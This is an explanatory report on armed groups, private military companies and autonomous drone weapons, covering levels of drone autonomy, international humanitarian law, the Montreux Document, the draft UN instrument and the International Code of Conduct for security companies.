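# Armed groups, private companies and autonomous weapons outside state control

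## Who the actors are and what counts as autonomous lethal capability

Armed drones are uncrewed vehicles, mostly aircraft, that carry a weapon or serve as one. For decades, a handful of states owned almost all of them. That changed when shops began selling quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that could carry a grenade in place of a camera. Insurgents, militias, drug cartels and private companies now use armed drones, and some engineers are trying to add software that does part or all of the pilot's work.

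Autonomous lethal capability is the ability to field autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human action once switched on. An actor has this capability when it can get such weapons, run them and replace the ones it loses, so a single successful test is not enough. Few actors outside state control are close to having this capability, though many have made some progress toward it.

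### Three kinds of actor

A non-state armed group is an organised armed force that is not part of any state's forces. Rebel armies and jihadist movements are clear examples. Drug cartels are harder to classify because they have weapons, ranks and territory but mostly no political programme, and governments tend to treat them as criminals.

A private military and security company (PMSC) is a business that sells armed protection, training, military support or combat. Its work can range from guarding embassies to carrying out combat missions, and one company may do both. Three states usually have some authority over it. These are the contracting state that hires it, the territorial state where it works and the home state where it is registered. The Montreux Document, published in 2008, uses these categories to set out states' duties when they deal with such companies.

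Freelance and commercial developers make tools that others use to fight. Some are ordinary firms with government customers. At the other extreme, British police in 2023 arrested a doctoral student for using a 3D printer to build "kamikaze" drones for the Islamic State. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) includes the case in its survey of extremist drone plots. A developer who only writes code or builds parts is not normally a party to any armed conflict, so the applicable law is mostly criminal law and export control.

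States control these actors to varying degrees. A state may command, hire, license, tolerate or fight an actor, and the relationship can change quickly. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were a paramilitary arm of the state until they went to war with the army in April 2023. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist group, spent more than ten years developing a drone unit while fighting the government, which it overthrew in December 2024.

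State support also falls short of state control. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) attributes the advanced drones of the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of Yemen, to their ties with Iran. Some of the weapons and know-how then leaked to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch and to al-Shabaab in Somalia, although the Houthis share neither group's ideology. Iran may have had a say in how the Houthis used its drones, but it is much less clear that it had any say in their spread to other groups.

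### Five steps of autonomy

In piloted flight, a person watches the picture from the drone's camera and steers until the strike. The common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Opponents can jam its radio link, and Russia responded to this in the war with Ukraine by running the link through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. A person still does all the flying, even though such drones look advanced.

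A drone on a **pre-set route** flies alone to a destination that the operator enters before launch. The basic version of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, works this way. Nobody has to watch it, and it will hit whatever is at the destination when it arrives.

In **terminal guidance**, a person picks the target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so it can still reach the target if jamming cuts the link. According to ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates*, machine vision in the final phase of flight is making drone strikes in the Russia–Ukraine war more effective. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms that build this function as a separate add-on for many kinds of drone. This matters for control because the add-on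 can change hands without the weapon.

A Swedish test in January 2026, which the press reported that September, is a clear example of a machine selecting its own target. A small drone from the arms maker BAE Systems, running software from the Swedish company Scaleout, flew over a snowy test range and detected several objects. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped its explosive. Amir (2026) writes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the system relied on a map that a human had drawn. People also set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, adds that a pilot stood by on an open link throughout and never stepped in.

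By the definition above this was an autonomous weapon, because the software chose what to strike, even though a map limited where the drone could strike. BAE's press release on the three-day demonstration doesn't mention the hit, so the details seem to come largely from Scaleout. The "NATO-backed" in Amir's title probably refers to Scaleout's place among the 2025 innovators in DIANA, the alliance's programme for new defence technology, which Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* mentions. Weapons that select their own targets are not new. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area and then dives on a target and explodes), has been in service since the 1990s and can find and attack radars whose position nobody knew at launch. The Harpy finds a radar by its signal, but this drone had to recognise a vehicle in the snow by sight, which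 is the new part.

Reports of such weapons in combat are harder to weigh. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten Ukrainian drones cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. The journal says it would be the first publicly reported case of its kind, which overlooks a disputed United Nations report on an attack in Libya in 2020. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports on a small Russian drone that crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and believe they can show that AI chose the final target. Neither claim has outside confirmation,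 and they come from a drone developer and a government at war.

In a **coordinated swarm**, several drones share information and divide the work among themselves. In a British test in Wales, described in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), eight quadcopters took off on their own. Two scouted ahead, the others tracked targets, and a human gave the order to strike. Ukrainian units have gone further. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that they use software from the startup Swarmer to decide which drone in a small squad attacks first, and when. In FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, a developer of the Norwegian army's swarm says the operator decides what should happen and the software decides how.

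A swarm is therefore not necessarily more autonomous than a single drone, because drones can coordinate without selecting their own targets. The Welsh swarm, whose strike a human approved, was less autonomous than the single Swedish drone. It is hard to judge a swarm's autonomy from a news report that doesn't make clear whether a person or the machine chose the targets.

Pilots still fly most of the drones that armed groups use, though groups with long-range models also use pre-set routes. This is partly a matter of skill. Paterson and Khalil write that autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, places to test and specialist knowledge, whereas almost anyone can get a 3D printer and a shared design file. They also list AI-assisted navigation among the technologies that lower the barriers. The two claims are largely compatible, because writing software that finds a target is much harder than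 buying a drone that steadies itself.

Armed groups also have less need for autonomy because piloted drones work. Jamming drives armies towards autonomy, but a group that loses drones to it can switch to fibre-optic cable, as some in the Sahel already have, without writing any targeting software. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, conclude that human skills, such as flying under fire and evading countermeasures, have spread from war zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not. They expect this to change if capable AI models reach armed groups, for instance through open-weight releases that anyone can download and run, but they decline to say when.

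### The minimum of law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds armed groups as well as states. Its shortest statement is common Article 3, so called because it is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. In a conflict inside a state's territory, it requires "each Party to the conflict" to treat humanely everyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including captured and wounded fighters, and forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentencing people without a proper court. Armed groups never signed the Conventions, and lawyers differ on why they are bound. Some hold that a state's ratification binds everyone on its territory, while others rely on customary law.

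Common Article 3 contains no rules on choosing targets, but customary law requires parties to distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. Small Wars Journal argues that these judgments require a human. It also notes that a drone that fights without a link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators would have little evidence. That loss would be worse with an armed group, which has no official archive for a court to open.

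The laws of war apply only once there is an armed conflict. Under the usual test, which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal gave in 1995, that means protracted violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Courts look at how intense the fighting is and how well organised the group is. Below that threshold, ordinary criminal law treats the violence as murder, explosives offences or terrorism. Criminal law still applies above it. Members of an armed group have no immunity for taking part in a civil war, so a state may try a rebel for killing a soldier even where the laws of war allowed the attack.

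A state is responsible for an actor that carries out its instructions or works under its direction or control, under a rule that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set down in 2001. It is also responsible for a company to which its law has given public powers, such as guarding prisoners. Control is hard to establish. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control over the particular operations. The court still held that arming and training the rebels broke American duties towards Nicaragua. A state can therefore break international law by arming a group without being responsible for what the group does with the weapons.

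A state has a duty of due diligence regarding actors it does not direct. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. The duty requires a reasonable effort with the means available, so a government that has lost half its territory to rebels may have met it even if it fails to prevent such acts.

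### From Mosul to the present counts

Violent groups' interest in drones predates the quadcopter. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had looked into a remote-controlled helicopter. Hezbollah in Lebanon ran the first known insurgent drone programme. But the Islamic State showed what shop-bought aircraft could do. It began buying drones in 2014, at first to scout and film propaganda, and used them to survey Syria's Tabqa air base before capturing it that year. By 2016 it was using them in attacks.

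While Iraqi government troops and their allies fought to retake the city of Mosul from October 2016 to July 2017, Islamic State quadcopters dropped grenades on soldiers and directed vehicle bombs towards them. Dass describes a bureaucracy behind these attacks, with a special unit called the Unmanned Aircraft of the Mujahideen, recruits trained in science and engineering, and front companies that bought parts across Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Holding territory made this possible because it gave the group room to experiment. People still piloted the drones remotely. Goxho (2026) treats the programme as a forerunner of today's drone warfare, above all because its know-how passed from one cell to another without a central command.

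According to the most recent count, by ACLED, a project that logs political violence worldwide, 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in an attack in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time that year. The often-repeated 2024 figure of 65 non-state actors with drones is out of date, but not all of the difference is growth. ACLED counts gangs and cartels as well as insurgents, and it includes any group that has used drones in a single attack.

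Counts of drone attacks need similar care. Under its coding guidance, ACLED (2026) records an "air/drone strike" only when no other fighting accompanies it, and the category includes strikes by crewed aircraft. If a drone drops a grenade during a gunfight, the event may therefore be recorded as a battle. States still carry out most drone strikes. The Russia–Ukraine war accounts for about four in five of those recorded worldwide since 2018, according to an estimate quoted by ASIS International. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state actors take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

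The practice can also spread quickly outside that region. Colombia's defence ministry counted no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian, and most hit police, army patrols or rival groups. Kempkey and colleagues report 5 cartel drone attacks in Mexico in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, when their series ends.

Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, including fighters and civilians, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That total includes strikes by both the army and the RSF. Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026) reports that drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN monitors documented in Sudan from January to October 2026. In Lebanon, Hezbollah flew Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004 and later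 used them to carry explosives.

Counts like these leave out most of what a government or a court would need to know about any one actor. Four further questions therefore apply to each case. What capability did the actor have in working weapons, rather than announced ones? How autonomous was that capability, on the scale from piloted flight to swarm, and according to whom? Did it come from a shop, a state, the actor's own workshop or a hired programmer? Which rule reached the actor? A rule reaches an actor if it applies, if someone enforces it, and if it changes what the actor can get or do. Common Article 3 applied to the Islamic State throughout the battle for Mosul, but the group kept buying drones.

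## The Montreux Document: rules for states that deal with private military companies

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American security company Blackwater fired machine guns and grenades into traffic at Nisour Square, a busy junction in Baghdad. Blackwater protected US diplomats under a State Department contract, and the guards were holding the square so that another team could bring an American official to safety after a car bomb. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead civilians, including a nine-year-old boy. The guards said insurgents had shot at them first, but FBI agents found no evidence of this and concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified.

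It was not clear that any court could try the guards. In 2004 the American-led occupation authority had exempted foreign contractors from Iraqi law for acts under their contracts. The United States had a law on crimes by contractors abroad, the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000. But outside the Defense Department it covered only people whose work supported that department's mission, and Blackwater was guarding diplomats. Within three weeks the House of Representatives voted 389 to 30 to close the gap, but the Senate never passed the bill.

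Prosecutors used the old law anyway, but in 2009 a judge dismissed the case because it relied on statements that the guards had been obliged to give to State Department investigators. An appeals court revived it in 2011. In 2014 a jury in Washington convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter. The appeals court accepted in 2017 that the 2000 law covered them, but it ordered a new trial for Slatten and found the other three men's 30-year sentences excessive. By late 2019, after retrials and resentencing, Slatten was serving life and the others between 12 and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

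The company lost business long before its guards were imprisoned. Iraq refused it an operating licence in January 2009, and the State Department let its Baghdad contract lapse that year. It changed its name twice and kept winning American government work. Its founder, Erik Prince, is also behind Vectus Global, which has taken part in an armed drone campaign in Haiti.

### Why the guards were not mercenaries

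Many people called the Blackwater guards mercenaries, but the legal definition is very narrow. It comes from Article 47 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. A mercenary is someone who

- is specially recruited to fight in an armed conflict;
- takes a direct part in the fighting;
- acts essentially for private gain;
- holds no warring party's nationality and does not live on land under a party's control;
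- does not belong to the armed forces of a party;
- is not on official duty for the armed forces of some other state.

A person has to meet all six conditions to fit the definition of a mercenary. The historian Geoffrey Best mocked it in *Humanity in Warfare* (1980) as too easy to escape. The Blackwater guards were Americans in a war that America was fighting, and their job was to guard people. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Montreux Document in a nutshell* explains that most company staff fall outside the definition because many are nationals of a party to the conflict, few have contracts to fight, and private gain is hard to prove as a motive. A government can also take a foreign fighter out of the definition by enlisting him.

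Article 47 also applies only to wars between states, and although it denies mercenaries the status of combatants and prisoners of war, it does not make their work a crime. A 1989 UN convention does, but fewer than 40 states have joined it, and the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom have not. A foreign pilot whom a company pays to fly armed drones in a war between two states comes closer to Article 47's definition of a mercenary than a Baghdad bodyguard did. He would still fall outside it if he lived in the country he flew for or joined its army.

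### What the document contains

The Swiss government and the ICRC began work on rules for private military and security companies in early 2006, before the Nisour Square shooting gave the later meetings an obvious test case. Seventeen states agreed on the text at Montreux on 17 September 2008, a year and a day after the shooting. They included both the United States and Iraq, as well as China, South Africa, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

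The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) reproduces the text with explanatory comments. The drafters defined the companies by what they do, "irrespective of how they describe themselves", so a firm cannot avoid the definition by calling itself a consultancy. To deal with shell companies, they defined the home state as the state where a company is registered or, if its main management is in a different state, as that state.

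Part One consists of 27 statements of law that already binds states. The most detailed statements concern the contracting state, which remains bound by its international obligations when it hires a company. It may not hire a company for work that the Geneva Conventions reserve for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. It must do what is in its power to make the company respect the laws of war, including by preventing and punishing violations.

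Hiring a company does not by itself make a state responsible for everything the company does. Part One restates the general rules on instructions, control and public powers, including the demanding test of effective control from the contra case. Under Part One, the state is also responsible if it has incorporated the company's staff into its regular forces, or if they belong to a unit under a command responsible to the state.

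Territorial states, home states and, more generally, all other states have similar duties to ensure respect for the law and to prosecute the gravest crimes. Companies must obey the national laws that apply to them. In the ICRC's view, a company as such has no obligations under international law, but its employees do. Most employees are civilians and are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Managers and officials may be criminally liable for crimes by staff under their effective control if they failed to control those staff properly.

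Part Two lists 73 good practices: 23 for contracting states, 29 for territorial states and 21 for home states. None is legally binding. Many are also worded tentatively, with verbs such as "consider" and "take into account", because the drafters wanted states with very different legal systems to be able to use them.

### One company and three states

Suppose state A hires a company to protect a supply road in state C, where there is a civil war. The company is registered and has its headquarters in state B. It plans to use armed guards and a few drones that can drop explosives.

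Before signing a contract, the hiring state should consider whether the work could draw the company's staff into the fighting and, if so, whether to give it to a company at all. It should also check the company's past conduct, owners, finances, training and weapons records, and should consider not choosing on price alone. The contract should require the company to respect the law, hold it responsible for its subcontractors and let the state cancel if the company breaks the terms.

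B has to decide whether its companies may sell this service abroad. The Montreux Document suggests that home states consider a licensing system, which would let B refuse the company an export authorisation or withdraw one later. C should run its own licensing system. It can require a bond that the company forfeits for misconduct, limit the number of staff and the amount of equipment, and restrict the weapons the company may bring in.

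Once the work starts, the state that hired the company should have officials on site who can oversee the contract, and it should keep the power to remove individual guards. The state where the company works should name a monitoring authority, fund it adequately and tell local people how to complain. The licensing office in the company's home state should keep in touch with its embassy in the country where the company works and with the other two governments.

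Suppose the guards open fire on a bus. If they committed a war crime or another crime under international law, such as torture, existing law requires the three states to investigate and prosecute, though a state that holds a suspect may in some cases hand him over to another for trial. But if the killings amount only to manslaughter, A and B may have no jurisdiction, so the document recommends that they consider establishing it over serious crimes by company staff abroad. C would normally have jurisdiction because the shooting happened on its territory, unless it has signed an agreement giving A's contractors immunity. The good practices therefore include settling jurisdiction and immunity when states negotiate such agreements.

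Under Part One, A owes the victims reparations if the guards' conduct counts as A's own, for example because they acted on A's instructions. Otherwise the victims depend on the civil law of the three states. The document lists providing for civil liability as a good practice for all three.

The scheme works less well if the client is a mining company instead of state A. There is then no contracting state, and the practices for contracting states are only suggestions to a private business. B may have no licensing law, and C may have lost control of the road. In that case the document accurately describes duties that nobody can carry out.

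This structure fits Nisour Square closely. The United States was both the contracting and the home state, Iraq was the territorial state, and the failures involved immunity, jurisdiction and supervision, all of which the good practices address. Following the practices could have made a prosecution quicker and more certain, but it would not have stopped a pardon, which none of the 73 practices covers.

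### Weapons, drones and autonomy

Under the Montreux Document's good practices on weapons, contracting states should check that a company acquires its weapons lawfully, that international law does not prohibit them and that the company has complied with contract terms on returning or disposing of them. The contract may specify which weapons the job requires. Territorial states should refuse a licence to a company with unlawful weapons. They should also have rules on possession, which may limit types and quantities, require companies to register weapons by serial number and calibre, and control what happens to the weapons after the job. Home states should have rules on the export and return of weapons.

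Neither part mentions drones or autonomy. The document still covers a company with armed drones, because its definition of military and security services includes the "maintenance and operation of weapons systems". State C in the example could keep the company's drones out by leaving them off the list of permitted weapons.

The detailed good practices, though, suit rifles better than drones. Registers of calibres, permits to carry a gun and secure storage of weapons when staff are off duty work best for items that are weapons from the day they leave the factory, but a commercial quadcopter becomes a weapon only when somebody attaches a munition. A company could also add terminal guidance to a drone it has already registered, and nothing in the good practices would prompt the state to ask about the software.

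The rule on the use of force is more useful. Contracting and territorial states should allow company staff to use force only when necessary to defend themselves or others, and should require immediate reports when they do. If C wrote this into its law, a company that sent out drones to find and strike fighters would be breaking that law, whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The company would also be breaking the law if C adopted the advice to keep companies out of work that could involve them in direct fighting, although each state decides how far to follow that advice.

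It is harder to hold someone accountable when software selects the target. The Montreux Document's provisions on accountability apply to people who commit crimes and to superiors who fail to control their staff, and a drone does not count as staff. A prosecutor would have to show what the person who launched the drone knew and intended. Flight logs and video might help, but the document's reporting practices were written without them in mind, so a state would have to use the licence or contract to require companies to keep these records.

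### Who has joined and what they changed

States join by writing to the Swiss foreign ministry to declare their support, and joining creates no new obligation. Sixty-one states and three international organisations have now joined, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*. Since December 2014 they have had a forum for comparing experience, which includes a network of national supervisory authorities.

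Some of the most active companies come from states that do not participate in the Montreux Document. Russia is not a participant, and the document had no effect on the Russian company Wagner. In early 2024, the 59 participating states also did not include the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, or three countries where Wagner had fought: Libya, Mali and the Central African Republic. So in those three countries, neither Wagner's home state nor the territorial state had made any commitment under the document. The legal duties in Part One still applied to all of these states, because they come from treaties and customary law.

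Tóth (2025) notes in *Current international efforts to regulate private military and security companies* that not all participants have passed laws on these companies either, but he gives no figures. Switzerland went furthest, with a law on security services abroad that took effect in 2015. It requires companies to declare such services in advance and forbids them to take a direct part in hostilities. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Private military and security companies* (2026), describes this law as the framework in which Switzerland applies the good practices.

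The United Kingdom, by contrast, chose industry standards over a licensing law. South Africa has had a strict law since 1998. Its parliament passed a tougher replacement in 2006, but the government has not brought it into force. In the United States, bills to extend criminal jurisdiction to contractors of every federal agency have failed repeatedly since 2007. The United States has the largest security contracts and helped to write the good practice on jurisdiction, but it has not adopted that practice in full. It has made more use of its buying power, for instance by writing industry standards into Defense Department contracts.

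None of this is strong evidence about the document's effect. A law passed after 2008 may have had nothing to do with Montreux, and a participant without a new law may already have had adequate rules. A proper test would compare the statutes, prosecutions and licence refusals in participating states with those in similar states that did not join.

### Whether the gap is in the law or in its enforcement

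The document's supporters see its main achievement as ending the idea, held by many commentators in the early 2000s, that private military companies operated in a legal vacuum. The laws of war already applied to company staff, and states already had duties towards the people whom those staff might harm, but nobody had put the rules together in a form that a procurement officer could use. Supporters also defend the choice of a non-binding text. A treaty would have taken many years to negotiate, as the ICRC explains, and governments disagreed strongly about whether such companies should exist at all. Because the text left that question open, both China and the United States could agree to it within three years.

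Critics mostly accept that there is no legal vacuum, but they complain that a state can endorse the Montreux Document, change nothing and face no consequence. The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, has pressed for a binding treaty for years. Scoop's *Calls for new international standards on private military* quotes one of its members, Gabor Rona, who was less worried about whether the companies' operations were legal than about weak safeguards against abuses. The panel credited the Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct, a set of voluntary rules for companies, but considered them insufficient.

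The Swiss government maintains that there is no gap in international law, but now acknowledges that supervision of the companies "remains fragmentary" and that in many cases nobody holds them properly to account. Parliamentarians at the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, noted with concern that regulation remained scarce despite the Montreux Document. The legal committee of their assembly, PACE, urges governments to endorse the document and also wants a binding regional framework, so the two approaches can be compatible.

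The disagreement is therefore about whether a treaty would improve enforcement. A treaty could oblige its parties to pass licensing laws and to give their courts jurisdiction over crimes abroad. Such jurisdiction would have removed the main legal doubt in the Blackwater case. In *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026), DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, attributes the rarity of lawsuits to unclear jurisdiction, loopholes in national law and weak courts. A treaty could fix the first two, but it would do little for a weak court in a country at war.

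Even a successful lawsuit can take many years. Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025), a briefing from an organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence in conflict, cites Al Shimari v. CACI. Iraqis formerly held at Abu Ghraib sued the American contractor CACI in 2008 over their torture there. A jury awarded three of them $42 million in November 2024, and CACI appealed.

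The strongest objection to a treaty is that the states that matter most could stay out of it, as they did with the mercenary convention of 1989. Russia could ignore a treaty as easily as it has ignored Montreux. A treaty might still affect a company whose home state refused to join, if the states that hire or host it became parties, but governments that hire such companies to avoid scrutiny are unlikely to sign. Tóth suspects that many states are comfortable with the current situation, and the record of the negotiations gives his view some support.

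### The proposed United Nations instrument

In May 2011, the UN's experts on mercenaries presented the UN Human Rights Council's *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011). Western governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had voted against opening the talks, and the draft did not advance. In 2017, the Council set up a new intergovernmental working group to develop a regulatory framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", so that states could join the talks without agreeing that the result would be binding.

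Nine years later, it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding. In the fifth draft, the article on weapons includes both "States Parties" and "States Participants" as alternatives, and both "should" and "shall". Choosing "States Parties" and "shall" would produce a treaty, while "States Participants" and "should" would produce something much like the Montreux Document.

The text goes further than Montreux in some respects. Tóth writes that the fourth draft would bar states from hiring companies to engage in combat, take prisoners or interrogate detainees. The ban on combat would cover armed drone strikes, whether piloted or autonomous. The draft would also cover companies wholly or partly owned by a state, whereas the Montreux definition refers to private business entities. Tóth objects that including companies with state ownership stretches the idea of outsourcing, and that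 the draft's definition leaves out payment. But the wider definition would make it harder for a government to run a military company and deny that the rules apply to it.

Article 11 of the fifth draft deals with weapons. Mosidze (2025), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, a working paper for the Geneva Academy, reproduces and criticises it. States would have to

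- control how companies buy, sell, move, store and dispose of conventional arms, including arms kept on ships in international waters;
- forbid companies to receive or use weapons that international law prohibits;
- forbid them to traffic in arms;
- refuse to authorise an arms transfer to a company where there is an overriding risk that it will lead to crimes under international law or to violations of human rights or the laws of war.

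The test of overriding risk comes from the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which governs the export of major weapons and small arms. Many states interpret an overriding risk as a clear risk, while the ICRC interprets it as meaning that harm is more likely than not. Mosidze finds the draft stricter than the treaty because the violations need not be "serious", but looser because it leaves out the risks of terrorism, organised crime and gender-based violence. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty would still have to consider those risks, because another paragraph of the draft preserves existing rules.

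Mosidze welcomes the provision on floating armouries, the ships that store guns for anti-piracy guards. His main criticism concerns diversion, which occurs when weapons reach an unauthorised user or an authorised user puts them to an unauthorised use. He reports that Wagner staff in the Central African Republic used weapons that foreign suppliers had sent to the state's forces under promises about who would use them. The draft doesn't mention diversion by name or require records of weapons transfers, and investigators can hardly trace weapons without such records. He also wants the rules to cover company personnel throughout, and to use "weapons" instead of alternating it with "conventional arms".

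The last point directly affects drones. Lawyers generally understand "arms" to mean factory-made, military-grade weapons, so a quadcopter that a company converted in its own workshop would certainly be a weapon but might not count as arms. The article also treats software inconsistently. Its paragraphs on prohibited weapons, trafficking and risky transfers cover "relevant technologies", which could include targeting software, but its paragraph on customs and other controls covers only parts and accessories.

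Article 11 does not mention drones or autonomous weapons. Its list of prohibited weapons includes weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, though no treaty bans cyber weapons. No general treaty bans autonomous weapons either, so the paragraph on prohibited weapons would not stop a company from using them unless a particular system was unlawful for another reason, such as being unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The list is still in brackets, and several delegations want to delete it.

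Mosidze cites a 2024 report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that private military and security companies were involved in nine per cent of drone incidents between 2018 and 2023. The figure probably covers only incidents involving non-state actors, since states carry out most strikes. None of his five recommendations deals specifically with drones or autonomy. A good rule on diversion and records would help with both, but would not settle whether a company may use software to choose whom to kill.

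According to Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, the revised fifth draft also fails to reflect how much companies now rely on surveillance technology, which hardly featured in their services when the talks began in 2017. Many delegations want the text to be "future proof". The mercenary experts were preparing a report on companies' use of technology, due at the Human Rights Council in September 2026.

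The working group held its seventh session from 27 to 30 April 2026. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for an effective international framework in a speech there, which Isenberg (2026) reposted in *High Commissioner Türk*. According to DCAF's July account, governments were less enthusiastic. Some feared a clash with their existing obligations or domestic law, and others did not want to burden companies that were operating lawfully. DCAF regards these concerns as legitimate and recommends leaving states some freedom in how they carry out the rules, but notes that the laws of war limit that freedom by forbidding amnesties for war crimes. Read strictly, that ban does not cover the Blackwater pardons, because the convictions were for murder and manslaughter under American law.

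States had not agreed on a final text or its legal status when DCAF wrote. The UN Human Rights Council (2023) had renewed the working group's mandate for three years that October. That term ended in autumn 2026, so the talks can continue only if the Council renews the mandate again.

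## The International Code of Conduct: rules that companies accept for themselves

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers sets rules for companies themselves, whereas states wrote the Montreux Document for other states, and companies cannot join it. Switzerland and the industry's associations launched the code in November 2010, according to the Swiss government's *Private security companies* (2013). Swissinfo traces it to the Blackwater killings in Baghdad. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), a Geneva body in which companies, governments and civil society groups share control, has overseen the code since September 2013.

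The amended *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (ICoCA, 2021) creates no legal obligations beyond those that companies already have. A company that joins promises to follow the Code even if its contract with a client leaves it out, and to include the Code in its contracts with staff and subcontractors. A guard who breaks the Code then also breaks his contract, so the company can dismiss him without waiting for a court. Under the Code, no company may cite a contract, a superior's orders or an armed conflict to excuse war crimes, torture or unlawful killing.

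In the early years a company joined by signing the Code, and nobody checked whether it kept its promises. Fifty-eight companies signed in November 2010, and 659 had signed by June 2013. Once ICoCA began to ask for reports and audits, most of them did not become members. About 100 companies belonged in 2020, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Code of conduct obliges private security companies to respect human rights*. ICoCA's annual report (2025) gives 113 members in October 2022 and 177 by November 2025. Only 85 of the 177 hold ICoCA's certificate, about one for every eight companies that had signed by 2013. Some signatories will have merged or left the trade, but the size of the drop suggests that many signed because signing required nothing of them in practice.

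### From joining to expulsion

Companies, governments and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve seats on ICoCA's board. In late 2025 ICoCA's government members were Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. One of the four government seats on the board was vacant. ICoCA's *Promoting Responsible Private Security* now also lists Belize and Panama as members. Panama has one of the world's largest shipping registers, which gives it a say over armed guards at sea. Sixty civil society groups from 25 countries are also members.

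A company can join as a certified member if it already meets the standards, or as a transitional member if it undertakes to meet them, normally within three years according to a factsheet by ICoCA (2020). It can also join as an affiliate, which has to report and accept monitoring but has no deadline for certification and no vote. A transitional member that misses its deadline loses its membership but may be eligible to stay on as an affiliate. Seventy of the 177 companies are affiliates, and under the Code they could remain so indefinitely.

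To be certified by ICoCA, a company must first obtain a certificate from an outside auditor under one of three standards: PSC.1, an American standard for security work on land; ISO 18788, its international counterpart; or ISO 28007, for armed guards on ships. ICoCA accepts certificates from about a dozen auditing firms, and then checks for itself whether the company's policies comply with the Code. The standards cover management systems, so the auditor checks whether the company has proper procedures for vetting, training, record-keeping and reporting, and whether it follows them. Such an audit can show that a company investigates every shooting, but it is not designed to decide whether a particular shooting was justified.

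Every company then sends ICoCA an assessment of its own performance each year, and ICoCA monitors companies from Geneva and through visits. ICoCA carried out what it calls its first field-based review only in December 2024, eleven years after it began work. UN human rights experts had alleged abuses at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company had the security contract. ICoCA's staff spoke to guards, managers, police, civil society groups and local people, and found no credible evidence against the company. They were not allowed to investigate the public security forces at the mine, so the review did not settle what had happened to the people in the UN allegations. ICoCA gave its detailed report to the company and to Barrick, and agreed to return.

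Complaints go to the secretariat, which registers and handles them under ICoCA's *Procédures relatives a la reception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020). The Code requires each company to run its own fair and accessible grievance procedure that offers effective remedies, and ICoCA's *Articles of Association* (2013) describe the central process as a way to "support Member companies in discharging their commitments". ICoCA therefore usually points a victim to the company's procedure first. If the victim shows that this procedure is unfair or useless, ICoCA can recommend changes or help the two sides negotiate, but it cannot order compensation. The board can suspend or expel a company that refuses to put things right or to cooperate in good faith.

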